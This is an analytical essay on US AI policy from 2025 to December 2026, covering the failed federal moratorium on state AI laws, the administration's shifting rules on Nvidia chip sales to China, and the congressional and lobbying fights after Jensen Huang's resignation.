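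The deciding break came when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew her support for a five-year version with exceptions that she had agreed on with Cruz. She said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", in a statement that *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* credits to POLITICO. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

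The size of that vote is misleading because Cruz himself voted with the majority once he had lost. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that the moratorium failed because of how Republicans had written it to fit reconciliation, not because almost every senator opposed a ban. The drafting explains part of the defeat, including the dispute over broadband money. But Blackburn objected to the ban's effects, and Tennessee had its own law to protect, the ELVIS Act, which covers AI imitations of musicians' voices.

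Her objection also shows a limit of the race argument. She could agree that the US should stay ahead of China and still doubt that a law protecting singers or children would make it lose its lead. Cruz's warnings about Chinese communists gave her no reason to think it would.

### Cruz at POLITICO's summit

Cruz pushed again for a moratorium on state AI laws in the autumn, partly at POLITICO's AI and Tech Summit on 16 September 2025. Cruz, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticised California's AI rules at the summit. They warned that the rules could weaken the US in its technology race with China, according to Akin Gump's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025). Cruz said that day that the moratorium was "not at all dead", as Whitford (2025) reported in *State AI law moratorium proposal 'not at all dead'*.

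The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* collects Cruz's remarks from that event and an Axios summit the same week. Cruz argued that the winner's values would shape AI, and that a Chinese victory would make it a tool of surveillance. He said that the American and European economies were the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50% larger because the US regulated the internet lightly while Europe did not.

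The comparison is a poor guide to China. Cruz also credited shale oil and gas for American growth, so internet rules can explain only part of the difference with Europe. And China built some of the world's largest internet companies, and AI that worries the US, under much heavier state control than Europe's, so strict rules don't always destroy a technology industry.

Cruz supported some rules, and reminded his audience that he had co-written the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes on request. He objected mainly to states writing general rules for AI, as California soon did. On 29 September Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed a narrower law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

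### The executive order and the rules in December 2026

Republican leaders next tried and failed to attach a moratorium to the NDAA, the annual defence policy bill. Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that described American AI companies as being in a race with foreign adversaries and state regulation as an obstacle to winning it. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

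An executive order can direct federal agencies, but overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In October 2026, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a continuing court fight over Colorado's law and noted that the US still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

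Congress moved towards a compromise in June 2026, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years instead of ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Unlike Cruz's moratorium, it offered some federal policy in exchange for suspending state laws.

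By September the effort had slowed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that lawmakers had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Representative Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican, still favored light rules, arguing that the US had to beat China. A former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed called that argument false, according to Foxhall and Dey's *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (2026).

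The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections changed the prospects for AI regulation more than the rules themselves. Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress want stricter regulation but that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Londono saw this as a chance for modest rules, but the result is just as likely to be no federal rules. That would leave the states as the main source of binding AI rules, which Cruz had said would help China win.

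## The fight over Nvidia's chip sales to China, April 2025 to December 2026

While Republicans in Congress cited the race with China as a reason to block state AI laws, the Trump administration changed its position several times on which American chips China could buy. Officials who favored sales and lawmakers who opposed them both cited the race, and until late 2026 the supporters of sales usually won. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was their leading advocate. When he resigned in November 2026, POLITICO reported on the companies trying to take over his influence.

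### From a ban to a share of the revenue

In early April 2025 Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. The White House then reportedly paused its plans to restrict the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 limits (Fortune, 2025). Either the pause was very short or the reports were wrong. On 15 April Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. The H20's TPP was below every published limit, so officials justified the requirement by citing the chip's fast memory and links, and the risk that a Chinese buyer would use it in a supercomputer.

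The administration reversed itself in July. After meeting Trump, Huang announced that Nvidia was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had promised it the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals, which American manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the sales on other grounds, calling the H20 a "deprecated chip" and saying the US should take market share from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

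These two explanations don't fit together well. If selling the H20 hurts Huawei and helps the US, the US should want to sell it anyway, so it is odd to offer the sales to Beijing as a concession.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected within days. According to the committee's summary of his letter, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese companies could mass-produce and was instrumental to DeepSeek's R1. The claim about R1 is weaker, because DeepSeek's own training figures count hours on the older H800, though H20s may well have helped to run the model. Later that month, twenty national security experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, sent Lutnick their own protest.

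In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the China sales. The administration was still refusing to allow sales of Nvidia's best chips, so Mario Morales, a chip analyst at the research firm IDC, went too far when he told Fortune (2025) that the deal showed national security "is not really the issue, or has never been the issue". But the payment did nothing to reduce whatever danger the H20 posed, and it gave the government a financial interest in approving more sales. It also raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

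On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. Moolenaar asked for a briefing and warned that the approval could undercut the "extraordinary strategic advantage" Trump had won in his first term, as Roy (2025) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. It stopped presuming against licences for chips like the H200 and began to judge applications case by case, with these conditions:

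- The chip's TPP had to be below 21,000, which let in the H200 at about 15,800 but kept out Nvidia's main chips of the next generation, called Blackwell.
- An independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips before they went to China.
- The seller had to show that American customers had enough supply, and could send China no more than half the volume it sold in the US.
- Buyers had to screen their own customers and keep the chips away from military users.

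Trump also put a 25% tariff on such chips when they entered the US, which they had to do for testing. This let the government collect its share as an import duty.

The volume limit still allowed large sales. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, which have as much computing power as about 3.3 million H20s. The military condition was hard to check once the chips were in China. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described critics who doubted such safeguards would work and saw a complete ban as the only sensible policy. Democrats accused Trump of using the chips as leverage in trade talks, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Some Republicans replied that the sales would make China reliant on a second-tier chip it couldn't make itself.

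### Would sales slow Huawei or supply China?

That Republican reply was also the chip industry's main argument. The argument is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will find it expensive to switch, and that Huawei will have less revenue to spend on catching up. Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, found that smaller chip companies followed Nvidia in making this argument and used Nvidia as a "heat shield" when lawmakers objected. China hawks answer that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else, so every chip sold helps them compete.

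The effect of Nvidia's sales depends largely on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of factories. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power a year, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can supply 40. If Nvidia sells 30, China gains 30 units and its chipmakers still sell everything they make. Now suppose the Chinese chipmakers could supply 90. China would gain only the 10 units it still lacked, and if buyers preferred Nvidia, the Chinese chipmakers would lose 20 units of sales, more than a fifth of their business.

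In 2025 China looked more like the first case. Moolenaar argued in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) that Nvidia could produce H20s at a scale its Chinese competitors could not match. He wanted a ban, but supporters of sales had made a similar point when they called Nvidia's chips better than anything China could make. The argument for sales gets stronger as Chinese factories improve, but China then also has less need for American chips.

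The software argument holds even while Huawei can't make enough chips, because Chinese companies may write their programs for Nvidia's and be slow to switch when Huawei has more to sell. That seems to me the best reason for allowing some sales.

 It does need Beijing's cooperation, though, and Beijing had watched Washington cut off the H20 in April with a single notice.

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Beijing also barred foreign AI chips from new state data-centre projects and tightened checks at ports, according to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. Huang said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had gone "from 95% to 0%". He had a reason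 to stress this loss, since it suggested that export controls give the market to Chinese rivals.

Beijing's behaviour weakens both sides' arguments. Nvidia had promised that the sales would make Chinese buyers dependent on its chips, but this largely didn't happen because their government told them not to buy the chips. If the sales only gave China computing power it lacked, as the hawks argued, Beijing should have welcomed them, but it restricted them instead. This suggests that Beijing, like Nvidia, thought the sales could take business from Huawei. Chinese companies may have disagreed with their government, and the smuggling that Huang later acknowledged suggests that many still wanted the chips.

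### The GAIN AI Act and the "doomers"

Congress first tried to limit the sales with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included it in the version of the NDAA it passed on 9 October 2025. The House version left it out, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*.

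Nvidia said its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". If that was true, the company could have met the GAIN AI Act's requirement to offer chips to Americans first with only some paperwork and delay. The bill would have reduced Nvidia's sales to China if chips were scarce, but then its claim about American customers would have been wrong. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* made a better objection, that the bill covered even older chips designed for foreign markets. Giving Americans first refusal on a chip they don't want would delay exports for no benefit.

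Nvidia also attacked the people behind the bill. The company's statement used the phrase "doomer science fiction" to describe Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, though Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) presented it as Nvidia's verdict on the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia soon used the "doomer" label more widely. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* described a lobbying campaign that portrayed the proposed rules as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear AI could destroy humanity. Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year.

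The label described the bill poorly. Its Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, is an Indiana Republican, and a rule about who gets chips first doesn't depend on any view about human extinction. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips in huge numbers, also supported the bill. Nvidia did have opponents of the kind it described, since some AI safety groups wanted tighter chip controls, but they were only part of the coalition.

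By 19 November 2025 Sacks was leading an effort to keep the bill out of the NDAA, with help from the White House office that deals with Congress, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). On 3 December Huang met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the bill out. Huang's meetings probably made little difference, because the White House had been working against the bill for at least two weeks.

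Huang criticised state AI laws on the same visit, warning that fifty sets of rules would endanger national security, according to Webull. Selling chips to China is consistent with that concern only if the sales slow China's chip industry more than they help its AI companies.

The January rule partly achieved the defeated bill's purpose by requiring enough supply for American customers. China hawks wanted firmer limits. They had already turned to the SAFE Chips Act, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, and then put more of their effort into the AI OVERWATCH Act. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced that bill, and his committee approved it in January 2026 with two votes against.

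Transformer's *Not everyone’s happy about Jensen Huang’s direct line to Trump* reported that people around the president thought Huang handled Trump better than any other technology executive did, but resented his habit of going over senior officials' heads. In the *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Huang had declined to testify in June 2026 and then dined privately with Republican senators.

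In July Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's draft of the next NDAA, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It was one of three export-control measures lawmakers were adding, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). By late October, White House officials were giving congressional staff feedback on the measures, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. The measures were therefore already advancing when the scandal over Huang broke in November.

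### POLITICO on the scramble after Huang

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 amid reports of extramarital affairs. One reported affair was with Alice Huang, an unrelated former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) noted that US intelligence officials suspect she worked for Chinese intelligence, but nobody has proved it. Also on 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

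POLITICO's article of 16 November covered the lobbying that followed, and Raw Story's *‘Five-alarm fire’* (2026) summarised and quoted it. POLITICO reported that AMD, Qualcomm and other chipmakers had "ramped up outreach to fill the Washington power vacuum left by Huang", and that major AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were "aggressively pushing for limits" on foreign sales of advanced chips. Two congressional aides said dozens of technology companies had contacted offices on Capitol Hill. "It's a five-alarm fire," said a chip industry lobbyist, who thought the scandal had made it nearly impossible for companies or friendly lawmakers to publicly oppose export restrictions.

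The smaller chipmakers no longer had Nvidia to take the criticism for them, and they did not all want what Nvidia had wanted. A person close to AMD told POLITICO that the loosening of export controls had seemed to favour Nvidia. AMD could press that complaint as easily by asking for better access to China as by supporting a ban.

The AI developers also had commercial reasons. POLITICO pointed out that they were among Nvidia's major customers. Limits on foreign sales would leave more chips for them and fewer for their Chinese competitors. Anthropic had been asking for tighter controls since at least January 2025, so the scandal can't be why it took that position. The difference in November was that the strongest company opposing tighter controls had lost its chief lobbyist.

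The lobbyist's phrase "five-alarm fire" is weak evidence of how serious the situation was, since lobbyists earn more when their clients are worried. The lobbyist's narrower claim, about what companies could say in public, held up well over the next few weeks in Congress but not at the White House. Political Wire's *Washington Leaves Door Open for Huang’s Nvidia Return* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both left open the possibility of Huang's return. Croucher had described Bessent as the leader of the camp that wanted to cut China off from advanced technology, and Lutnick as the leader of the other, so an official could evidently support Huang without supporting his chip policy.

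### Megaspeed and the December hearing

The policy question is whether restricted chips reached China through Megaspeed. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export-control violations, and US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026).

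Both statements could be true. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into computers and sell those to their own customers. Importing chips into another country also doesn't prove that anyone moved them on to China. Megaspeed could have kept them and rented them to Chinese companies, which US rules generally allowed until BIS issued its remote-access rule that November.

By 3 December Huang was chief executive again and testifying to the Senate Banking Committee. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump had called Huang twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Huang told the senators he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

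In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. This careful denial concerns what Nvidia believed and leaves open whether the company ignored warning signs. He also said he had never given Alice Huang confidential information.

The statement repeated the race argument ("America must win the global AI competition") and the claim that the world's AI should run on American technology. But Huang added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, which is close to the principle of the GAIN AI Act. Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" The exchange appears in Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to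 Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

Republicans were as hostile as Democrats. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that Huang had been arrogant rather than naive, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. Warren also criticised the administration, asking why it had let Huang put national security at risk, according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December. Trump wrote during the hearing that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should carry on if it found nothing important, as PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported.

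### The defence bill

That morning Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, had backed the chip bills "for the first time", POLITICO reported in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). POLITICO called his support "a significant endorsement". Faisal wrote that Scott's approval was the last the bills needed to go into the NDAA, whose final text congressional leaders were about to release.

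| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment in China, with 150 days for allied countries to adopt matching controls |

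The MATCH Act addresses part of the argument for selling chips. If the US refuses to sell, Huawei gains customers, but it can't supply them without factories, which depend heavily on equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands. The Chip Security Act addresses what may have happened at Megaspeed, where stopping direct sales apparently didn't stop the supply. Nvidia had begun to take similar steps voluntarily, announcing on 30 November that specialised cloud companies outside the US would have to use its tracking software.

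The AI OVERWATCH Act would change little at first. The US wasn't selling Blackwell chips to China, and Nvidia had already stopped selling the H200 there, according to Faisal. Congress would also struggle to block a licence within its 30 days, because the president could veto the resolution. The ban would mainly stop Trump from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade deal, as Lutnick said the administration had done with the H20. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the ban could expire in mid-2028, about seven months before he leaves office.
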